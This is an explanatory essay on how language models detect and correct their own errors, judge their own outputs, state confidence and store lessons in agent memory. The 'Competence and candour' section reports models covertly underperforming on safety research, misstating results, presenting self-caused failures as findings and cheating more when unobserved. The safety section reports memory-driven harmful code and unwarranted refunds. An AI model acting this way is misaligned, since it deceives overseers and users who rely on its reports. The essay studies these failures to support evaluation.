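Correcting an error can involve detecting it, locating it and fixing it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* measured these separately on 500 school mathematics problems. It collected each model's wrong solutions, then asked the model in one prompt whether the solution was correct and in another to verify and correct it. In a further test, the model guessed which step was wrong and then received that guess as a hint.

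| Model | First accuracy | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected | Corrected with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |

The strongest model, DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors, but the difference could be chance. It corrected five of its 30 errors, which is compatible with a true rate from 6% to 35%, while GPT-3.5's 45 corrections are compatible with a rate from 20% to 34%. The evidence for the proposed explanation, that strong models make "deeper" mistakes, is also weak. DeepSeek attributed 77% of its errors to logic or to how it had set up the problem, and GPT-3.5 attributed 62% of its errors to calculation, but each model was classifying its own mistakes.

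Claude 3 Haiku's results show that a model can correct an error without detecting it. It corrected 43 solutions but had recognised only 15 as wrong, so it had accepted at least 28 of them when asked. A model asked to correct a solution can simply solve the problem again, and its second attempt may be better. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is harder to interpret because the experiment tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

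The hints roughly halved the correction rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. The paper concludes that hints hurt all three models, but its own figures show DeepSeek improving from five corrections to eight. The hints were the models' own guesses about where the error was, so a bad hint could direct the model to a sound step instead of the faulty one. Accurate locations seem to help, since Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models could repair an error when told where it was but had trouble finding it themselves.

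Knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee that a model can usefully criticize its own work. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave small models their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, then asked them to write a hint that would help without revealing the answer. When the models retried the questions with their hints, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points. Longer hints tended to help less, often because they were repetitive or strayed from the problem. These models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may well write better hints.

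### The self-correction blind spot

Models often correct a mistake in someone else's text but miss the same mistake in their own. Tsui (2025) called this the self-correction blind spot and found that adding the word "Wait" could prompt a model to correct itself. He attributed the problem to a shortage of correction examples in post-training data.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether the cause was the text itself or its apparent source. Chat systems label each part of the context with a role, such as user, tool or model. The researchers planted a false statement in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept the problems where the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning and name any mistake. In some versions, they also repeated the false statement word for word as a user message, a tool output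 or an entry in the system's memory.

The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten of them, at least one of the outside roles made the model significantly more likely to identify the statement as wrong. The best role raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B identified the false statement 17% of the time when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and 70% when it also appeared as a memory. Repeating the statement within the model's reasoning added only 7 points, so repetition wasn't the main cause of the increase. Putting the repeated statement in a separate, unlabelled block instead added 23 points, and labelling that block as memory added another 30.

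These gains were in naming the error. Changes in the final answers were not statistically significant, though 30 problems in each combination may have been too few to detect moderate effects. The models had often worked out the correct answer without mentioning the false step. If the retailer asked its assistant to review a draft reply as though a colleague had written it, the assistant might criticise the draft more openly, but these results don't show that the customer would get a better reply.

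In another test, the source of the statement did affect the final answer. On mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved, the model adopted a planted false answer about 83% of the time when researchers put it in the model's own reasoning, but no more than 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside role. But an instruction to treat its memory as true and not verify it raised the rate for false memories from 3.3% to 70%.

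Chen, Su and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the blind spot, because it gives models much more practice responding to other people's messages than challenging their own reasoning. If so, different training could remove it. DeepSeek-R1, which had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning, identified the planted error every time in a small test, whatever the error's source. The study's errors were artificial, and the researchers chose problems where the model had already failed to react, so the results don't show how often the blind spot affects ordinary work.

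### Do models prefer their own work?

A model judging answers may also favour its own. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a study of hiring in which language models consistently preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for quality. With such a bias, the retailer's assistant could choose its own reply over a better one from a member of staff.

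A model's preference for its own answers is a bias only if those answers aren't better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to test whether the preference was justified. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but largely because those answers were more often right. Harmful preference, where a model favours its own wrong answer, was most persistent on questions the model answered badly. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this harmful preference.

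A model that can't answer a question may also be unable to judge any answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared each judge's votes for its own answers with its votes for another model's answers in similar cases. In this comparison, only 51% of the examples of self-preference from earlier research remained statistically significant.

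*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own answers over others of similar quality. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers of 20 models to 100 requests, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. They measured how often each model chose its own answer, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose an equivalent answer by another model over one of the same quality. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

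More capable models were not reliably less biased. Asking the judge to compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the models where it was large. These results depend on two scoring models' ratings of which answers were equal in quality, and those ratings matched human judgements in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases.

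An answer's style can reveal who wrote it, so Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's choices. Without labels, they showed no overall preference for their own, after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time. The researchers then labelled the choices "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The ratings depended on the label, regardless of who had made the selection. On a seven-point scale, models' own selections averaged 4.92 when labelled as their own and 4.50 when labelled as another model's, while other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48.

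This effect matters for a critique-and-revise loop, which normally tells the model that it is reviewing its own answer. If the label adds the same amount to every draft's score, the model can still rank the drafts correctly. But SELF-REFINE can stop when a score is high enough, so an inflated score would make it stop too soon.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. They may have favoured their own work because it was theirs, or they may have failed to see why the human work was better. In either case, a loop that keeps whichever version the model prefers would discard the better one.

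### Calibration and the effect of training

A model that sometimes misjudges its work could still be useful if it reported lower confidence when it was more likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the retailer's assistant gives 100 replies, of which 70 are right, and states its confidence in each. If it states 90% every time, it is overconfident by 20 points. If it states 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the retailer can't tell which replies to check. The assistant would be just as well calibrated, and more useful, if it stated 90% for 60 replies, of which 54 were right, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 were right. A person who checked only those 40 doubtful replies would find 24 of the 30 errors.

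In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer's age and sex. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
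| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Three models were highly confident but did no better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5 was correct much more often than its stated confidence implied. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost matched its average accuracy, but this alone doesn't make its confidence in individual answers useful. For five of the six models, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be correct, and for some models they were less likely.

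Three texts are too few to estimate how well calibrated these models are in general. Lee also chose texts likely to mislead, since the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. The texts are a good test of whether a model detects that a case is unfamiliar, and most of these models did not.

After the models learned the writers' real ages, Lee asked them to explain their guesses. One model mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, but it had been the least accurate and most confident of the six. A good explanation of a past mistake is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid later mistakes.

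Lee cites research by Xie and colleagues (2026), which found that supervised fine-tuning tends to produce calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation tend to produce overconfidence.

For example, suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. A model trained to predict the right answers minimises its loss by giving A a probability of 70%. If reinforcement learning instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. Under the penalised objective used in RLHF, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.4/β), which is about 55 when β is 0.1. The probability of A then rises from 70% to 99%, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

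The model now gives the likelier answer almost every time, which raises its accuracy from 58% to 70%. But anyone who treats its probabilities as a measure of confidence will think it is almost certain of its answers.

The confidence a model states in words also depends on what training rewards. If raters find a confident tone convincing, RLHF can teach the model to sound sure. Developers could instead penalise the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 70% of the time would then receive a lower average penalty for stating 70% confidence (0.21) than for stating 90% (0.25).

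When a model critiques its own answers, it uses the same weights that RLHF changed. If training has made the retailer's assistant inclined to agree with insistent customers, it may also approve an agreeable reply when it checks its work. A neutral prompt might avoid this, but a critique by the same model is not an independent check on its training.

Post-training does not reliably make models better judges of their own answers. In a mathematics test by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, choosing among its own answers raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 2 70B, which had only been pre-trained, by 2.2 points. Doing the same lowered the accuracy of the chat version, which had also been through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, by 5.9 points. Both versions of the newer Llama 3 70B gained slightly.

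### Why more judgements help only with random errors

A model's verdict can vary from one attempt to the next. Taking a majority vote over several attempts corrects random errors but not systematic ones, as with human raters. Suppose the assistant checks 100 replies. On 80 of them, each verdict has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 20, the assistant has misunderstood the policy, and each verdict has only a 20% chance of being right.

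A single round of checking gives 56 correct verdicts on the first group and four on the second, 60 in total. With 101 verdicts on each reply, the majority is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second. The total rises to 80, and more votes can't raise it further. The second group gets fewer correct verdicts than it did from a single round, and because about 80% of the votes on each of its replies agree, the wrong verdicts may look trustworthy.

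Averaging repeated scores from the same model and prompt reduces random variation but not bias. Suppose a model's scores for a draft vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, and telling it that the draft is its own raises each score by 0.4 points. Averaging 25 independent scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 points but leaves the 0.4-point bias unchanged. Leaving out who wrote the draft might make the scores more accurate, as might giving the model a fact it lacked, such as the text of the refund policy.

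### Competence and candour

Even a model that detects a fault may not report it. In work by Chen, Su and colleagues, models often recalculated an answer correctly without mentioning the false step, which need not be an attempt to hide it. In a more troubling case, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Better error detection wouldn't fix this, because the user still wouldn't hear about the problem.

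It can be hard to tell which ability a model lacks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. It may not have detected that its own settings caused the failures, or it may have detected this and left it out. Readers can't tell which from Astra's report alone, but anyone who checked the settings would find the mistake in either case.

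The same approach exposed a false report by Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post describing tentative tests, peralice (2026) found that the model seemed remarkably honest. Automatic graders had marked a few of its solutions as cheating, but its explanations were so convincing that peralice first suspected the graders. Comparing the explanations with the code showed that the model had misstated the numbers its solutions used, in ways that mattered to the result.

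Self-reports can still be useful when someone checks them against outcomes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Owen and Bye didn't have to rely on the agents' claims because they could measure how much each technique improved a model. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

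The retailer could test how well its assistant's warnings identify errors in a similar way. Suppose the assistant flags ten of 100 replies as doubtful, and staff find that eight of the ten are wrong. They also check 30 of the 90 unflagged replies and find three errors, which suggests about nine errors among all 90. So 80% of the flagged replies are wrong, compared with about 10% of the unflagged ones. The warnings are a good guide to which replies to read first, but they miss about half of the errors.

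Such estimates hold only if the assistant behaves the same way when nobody is checking. In one of peralice's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told in the prompt that the test measured agents' behaviour. The retailer should therefore sample ordinary conversations, with nothing in the context to suggest that anyone will check them.

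## How deployed agents store lessons for later tasks

Unlike a critique-and-revise loop, an agent with a textual memory keeps its corrections, as notes that the surrounding software adds to the context of later tasks. A single note can influence thousands of conversations. Most such systems repeat four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. A judge decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. A model, usually the agent's own, writes a lesson based on the record of the attempt.
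4. On later tasks, the software puts some or all of the stored lessons into the agent's context.

In symbols, the memory after task i is

Mᵢ = C(Mᵢ₋₁, record of task i, result of task i)

where C is the model that writes the notes. The agent had Mᵢ₋₁ in its context while it worked, so the record of task i also depends on the earlier notes. A mistake in an early note can therefore affect every later one.

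Some agents run this cycle indefinitely. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that spend most of their time asleep. Such an agent wakes for an event such as a message or a scheduled task, does the work, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep.

### From retries to lasting notes

Reflexion (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) was an early system that used written lessons to retry the same task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and kept it in its context for the next try, so the reflection only had to help with the task that had produced it. For questions with known answers, software checked the model's answer against the correct one. For programming, the model wrote its own tests to check its code.

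Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank carry lessons over to different tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, a Salesforce study by Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), describes how both work. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into reusable procedures, such as the steps for finding an order on a shopping site. It discards duplicates and puts all the procedures into the context of every later task. ReasoningBank learns from failures as well as successes. It stores more general insights, and a search step picks the most relevant ones for each task. In the original experiments with both systems, a language model judged whether an attempt had succeeded, and Ye and colleagues found such verdicts noisy.

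Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE (2025), builds up a list of short tips. The model attempts the task in one call, works out what to learn from the attempt in a second, and adds the lesson to the list in a third. ACE edits the list item by item because a model that repeatedly rewrites a whole document can lose useful details. It checks the attempt against the correct answer when one is available, and otherwise relies on signals from the task itself, such as whether the agent's code ran.

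### Dreaming

These systems write notes as the agent works, before it knows what later tasks will require. Anthropic's "dreaming" adds a review between tasks. It launched on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reads the stored notes and the records of past sessions, looks for patterns and reorganises the notes. It can find mistakes that recur across sessions, or preferences that a team shares. If the retailer's assistant had left the discount off one item for five different customers, each conversation would contain only one mistake, but a review of all five could reveal the common cause.

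Customers can let dreaming change the memory automatically, in which case the model judges each lesson, or have a person review the changes and make the final decision. Anthropic launched a separate grader, called outcomes, at the same time, but it checks an agent's work rather than its notes. According to the announcement, dreaming raised completion rates roughly sixfold in tests by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The announcement does not give the starting rate, so the practical improvement is hard to judge.

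### One wrong note, many wrong answers

Textual memory relies on the assumptions of the critique-and-revise loop and also assumes that a lesson is true and applies to the later tasks in which the agent uses it.

Suppose the retailer has replaced its old help page, and the assistant now correctly tells customers that they have 14 days to ask for a refund. One parcel arrives two weeks late, so a member of staff gives that customer 30 days. The customer is delighted, and the assistant stores the note "Customers have 30 days to ask for a refund." The staff member's decision was sensible, but the note applies the exception to every customer.

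Suppose the assistant receives 200 refund questions a day, the software retrieves the note for 60% of them, and the assistant follows it in 90% of those cases. It then gives 108 wrong answers a day. Without memory, the misunderstanding would have affected only one conversation. Customers like a longer deadline, so they may rate these conversations highly, which may lead the assistant to write more notes that confirm the first.

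By then, deleting the original note may not be enough. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of changes that lets developers trace a memory to the agent and session that produced it. With such a log, the retailer's staff could find the conversation about the late parcel, but they would also have to check the notes the assistant wrote while following the wrong rule.

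A simple calculation shows how accurate notes need to be. If a note suits a share q of the tasks in which the agent uses it, raises the success rate by g points on those tasks and lowers it by l points on the rest, its average effect is

qg − (1 − q)l

If g is 5 and l is 20, the note is worth keeping only if it suits more than 80% of those tasks. Using it more often multiplies the benefit or harm but doesn't change whether the note helps or hurts overall.

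### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

Ye and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on three sets of web-browsing tasks. WebArena has 812 tasks on sites such as shops, maps and forums. VisualWebArena has 910 that also require the agent to understand images. The 267 tasks they used from SCUBA cover office work in customer-management software. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini acted as the agent and wrote the notes.

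Earlier studies usually reported a single run through the tasks in a fixed order. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times, starting each run with an empty memory, and also tried two shuffled orders on WebArena and VisualWebArena. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed in the default order.

| Method | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8 | 54.9 | 29.7 |
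| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 54.5 | 28.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 55.6 | 31.1 |

Agent Workflow Memory made the agent slightly worse on all three. ReasoningBank made it slightly better, but its gain of 1.5 points on WebArena was not statistically significant. The original ReasoningBank experiments showed a much larger gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 of the WebArena tasks. The newer agent completed 55.3% of those tasks without memory. Its notes may have added little because it could already do much of what the older agent had to learn.

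Memory also made the results vary more between runs. Across the two methods and the three benchmarks' 12 groups of tasks, variation rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, so any one of these comparisons could be due to chance. But one would expect variation to increase when runs that begin with small random differences go on to build different memories.

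Shared notes also make errors occur together. If 100 answers each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, they will contain ten errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If all 100 depend on one note that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the average is still ten, but the standard deviation is 30, because either every answer is wrong or none is. A retailer that tested such an assistant once could easily see a perfect run and conclude that its memory was safe.

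The order of the tasks had a larger effect than Ye and colleagues' choice of method. In two of the task sequences they plotted, the agent without memory completed about 75% of the first tasks but less than 40% after the 150th. The default order therefore works as a curriculum that starts with easy tasks, which a deployed agent would not get because customers' requests do not arrive in order of difficulty. The benchmarks are probably ordered this way because their writers began with simple tasks.

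When the researchers shuffled the order of WebArena's tasks, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points over the agent with no memory became a loss of 4.5 points. In one of the shuffled orders, Agent Workflow Memory fell to 49.1%, a loss of 5.7 points. Slower learning alone can't explain these losses, because an agent that learned nothing should still have matched the one without memory. Some of the notes must therefore have been harmful. On VisualWebArena, shuffling also hurt Agent Workflow Memory but had less effect on ReasoningBank.

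### Poor lessons from correct grades

An unreliable judge could explain such losses, because a model that mistakes failed attempts for successful ones will store bad procedures. Ye and colleagues largely ruled this out by giving the note-writing model the benchmark's own result for each task. These results were accurate except when the scoring software occasionally marked a correct answer wrong, which led to some spurious notes. The model still had to infer why each attempt had succeeded or failed, and which parts of it would be useful again.

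The agent's notes on map tasks show how storing lessons can go wrong. When the map site failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the distance between two places with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere. Roads are rarely that direct, but the estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct. The agent then stored the formula as a useful method and applied it to later tasks, including questions about travel time that the site's route planner could have answered. The agent retrieved the formula more often in runs where it had stored it earlier.

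Other notes contained advice that the agent could not follow. In many, the advice was to use an API, a direct connection between programs, but the agent could only click and type in a browser. In some, it was to ask the user for confirmation. That would often be sensible, but no user was there to reply, and the agent could wait until its time ran out.

Ambiguous requests led the agent to write irrelevant notes. One user mentioned grinding their teeth and asked to see something that might help. The agent was supposed to find a product on a shopping site, such as a mouth guard, but it advised seeing a dentist. It was correctly told that it had failed, but not what the user had wanted, so it wrote a note about gathering more details from patients before giving medical guidance.

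Ye and colleagues then gave the note-writing model the benchmark's scoring criteria for each task and the error messages from the web pages, and told it to leave out advice about APIs and user confirmation. ReasoningBank's score on WebArena rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other. The researchers calculated that this recovered 31% of the loss in the shuffled orders. Both scores remained below the agent's 54.8% without memory.

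Much of the added information came from people. The benchmark included the scoring criteria, and the researchers knew which advice to forbid because they had read the bad notes. A retailer could also read its assistant's notes and tell it which kinds of lesson to stop writing, but only after the problems had appeared.

### How newer models take notes

More recent results are better, at least for agents that receive good feedback. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the problem that a model must decide what to remember before it knows what comes next. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account by a Chinese technology outlet, describes the experiments. In one, Claude models queried a database to answer a series of questions. After each answer, the model learned the correct one and could write a note for later. Every question began a new session, so the model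 could carry information forward only in its notes.

Park (2026) reports in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a Korean summary of the study, that memory raised the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838 and that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. These gains are far larger than those Ye and colleagues found, but the tasks were more favourable to memory. All the questions concerned the same database, and the model received the right answer each time instead of only a pass or a fail.

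The models' notes differed in how well they separated facts from guesses, as 机器之心 describes:

| Model | Typical notes |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files of untested guesses about why answers were wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One reference document that marks which facts the model has checked |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, with corrections for wrong ones |
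| Claude Opus 5 | Rules with the evidence for them, earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls |

Opus 5 was the first of these models to complete the whole cycle of recording a failure, proposing a cause, testing it and storing the result as a rule. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also completed it and scored about the same as Opus 5 with memory.

Older models gained most from instructions on how to use their notes. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes less than half the time before answering. A prompt to read them first and then test its guesses nearly doubled its score, so poor use of memory had been holding it back. Sonnet 5 read its notes first about nine times out of ten without a reminder. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 only needed to be told that a memory folder existed, and a rigid rule could make them do worse. When Anthropic told them to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory, presumably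 because their notes left out the queries that had worked.

Anthropic also had models play *Pokémon Red*, a long video game in which badges mark the player's progress. After about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. It had made a separate file for each battle, item and character, and much of this soon went out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move. Claude Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. It left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position, and kept plans, routes and strategies.

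Fable 5 is a much more capable model in general, so its better notes may account for only part of its lead. Even its notes were not always well supported. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded on the next attempt. It then stored a rule to change the timing after three or more failures in a row. The eighth attempt might have worked without the change, so this one success is weak evidence for the rule.

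### Wrong, outdated and missing notes

The same game provides an example of a wrong note and its repair. The player has to cross Mount Moon from west to east, and a ledge near the western entrance drops the player back onto the road leading to the mountain. Claude used a building called the Pokémon Center as a landmark, but recorded that it was on the eastern side when it is on the western side. When Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and recorded this in its notes. It walked on, fell off the ledge and blamed the fall on having gone too far west.

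Claude fell back to the earlier road three times and never reached the next city. The researchers also ran a dreaming step on the memory folder that contained the error, in which Claude compared its notes with the record of the game, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it crossed the mountain and reached the city. This is one case, but both attempts began with the same mistaken memory, so the correction plausibly explains the different outcomes.

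The repair worked because the record contained evidence of where the building was. Likewise, Dreaming could fix the retailer's note because the conversation about the late parcel shows a staff member making an exception. But if a customer had insisted on 30 days and the assistant had agreed, the record would contain the false claim and no correction. The model would then need the refund policy to find the mistake.

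A note can also be correct when the agent writes it and become wrong later, as the retailer's 30-day limit did. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent with no memory scored 0.31. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, as did one that replaced earlier entries with the latest. An old note may keep an agent from looking up the current facts, which it might have done without the note.

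A stored lesson can help an agent only if it is loaded when the agent needs it. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test. Its software chose six memory entries before the agent saw each puzzle, and the right rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. Loading every entry would ensure that the right rule was included, but it would also use up context and put every wrong note into every session. According to 机器之心, the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also warns that models follow long instruction files less closely. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the rest.

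Dreaming can build a better index, but its value depends on the task. Anthropic had Claude write a wiki (a set of linked pages) about some 350,000 internal files from a software company it had bought. Claude then answered 25 questions about the files. Its answers met 53% of the scoring criteria when it could only search the files, and 61% when it also had the wiki. A wiki brought no clear benefit where a search of one document could find most of the answers. On another task, Claude wrote a wiki 1.77 times as long as the documents it was supposed to condense.

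In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, an article on the blog of the software company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) reports that with strong models, dreaming added nothing to what an agent could achieve by searching the raw logs of its past work. The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic's wiki organised a huge collection of company documents, while Kumar tested agents' memory of their own activity. If a strong model can find what it needs in the logs, it doesn't have to rely on an earlier summary that might be wrong.

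### Memory and safety

The studies so far measured whether memory helped agents complete tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also changed how agents responded to harmful requests. They used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past work, with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent first spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary software problems. They then put its strategies into the context and asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before it had any memory, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests that successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

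Even accurate strategies can have this effect. Advice on solving programming problems can be sound for repairing software and still encourage the model to treat a malicious request as another problem to solve. Checking each note for accuracy would not reveal this danger, so the retailer would also have to test how its assistant behaves with the notes in its context.

Shao and colleagues found a different problem with memories that record how users rated past actions. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a history of actions and feedback, then a new request for which repeating the well-rated action would be wrong. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The seven models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Without the memories,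 none did so in any case. The researchers designed the histories to be misleading, so these figures measure how readily models copy a bad shortcut, not how often one arises in normal use.

In another experiment, a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds of simulated conversations and was tested on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then associated refunds with high ratings. Ten requests are a small test, but the event that changed the agent's behaviour is visible in the logs.

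Raters who prefer pleasant answers are also a problem for RLHF, but a single rating matters more when an agent stores lessons as notes. RLHF usually averages over many comparisons, so one generous rating has little effect on the reward model. In an agent that stores notes, one rating can lead to a note that affects every conversation in which the agent retrieves it.

Agents behaved more safely when the researchers told them to treat memories as references and decide for themselves. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of harmful behaviour in the hand-written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both rates were still much worse than without memory.

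Agents can become less safe whether or not their weights change. Shao and colleagues also tested models that had updated their own weights through training, including some trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding tasks and learns from solving them. Every model trained on data it had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one of them, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

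Textual memory is easier to undo than changes to a model's weights. If the retailer deletes all of its assistant's notes, the next conversation starts from the same weights and instructions as before the assistant began to learn. To undo self-training, a developer has to restore a saved copy of the earlier weights or train the model again.

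## Which defects each approach can repair

Deleting a note is easier than undoing training, but whether a note can fix a defect depends on the cause. The table sorts defects by cause, assuming that the critique-and-revise loop has no external feedback.

| Defect | RLHF | Prompt-based loop | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing or outdated local fact, such as the refund limit | Poor fit | Fails until someone adds the fact to the context | The fact is not in the weights, and a critique cannot supply it |
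| A slip the model can recognise on a second look, such as a wrong refund total | Makes slips rarer if raters notice them | Often works | The model has the figures and knows the method |
| A missing skill or piece of general knowledge | Helps if the model sometimes succeeds already | Mostly fails | The critique comes from the same weights as the answer |
| A tendency present in every conversation, such as sycophancy | Reduces it if raters mark it down | Helps in part | The tendency can affect the critique too |
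| An error the judge shares | Reinforces it | Approves it | Nobody in the process can see that the answer is wrong |

RLHF is a poor way to teach the 14-day limit. Raters would have to know this retailer's policy, the developer would have to train that policy into a model that other retailers also use, and the next policy change would require another round of training. Adding a line to the system prompt fixes the defect starting with the next conversation.

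A prompt-based self-improvement loop can catch an error in the refund total while the customer is waiting, though a calculator can do so more reliably. RLHF can only make such errors less common in future.

Switching from revising text to training weights does not help if the judge shares the error. Suppose the raters and the model both apply the discount to delivery by mistake. Training rewards the wrong total of £56, and the model approves the same total in the self-improvement loop. Fixing the error requires a different judge, such as the person who wrote the discount rule.

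A wrong answer can have several causes, so the retailer should test for them before choosing a repair. If the assistant says that the guarantee covers the wet phone, staff can add the guarantee's text to the context and ask again. A right answer suggests that the model lacked a fact. If it is still wrong, they can ask the question neutrally, without a customer insisting. A right answer then suggests sycophancy, while a consistently wrong one suggests that the model cannot interpret the guarantee.

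### GEPA against GRPO

The loop in the table judges its own work, so its failures do not show how much a better text could achieve with a better judge. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, tested this by comparing a method that rewrites prompts with one that trains weights. Their method, also called GEPA, works as follows:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool and tries it on a few training tasks.
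2. A language model reads the record of the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and writes a revised prompt.
3. If the revised prompt scores better on the same tasks, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a larger validation set.
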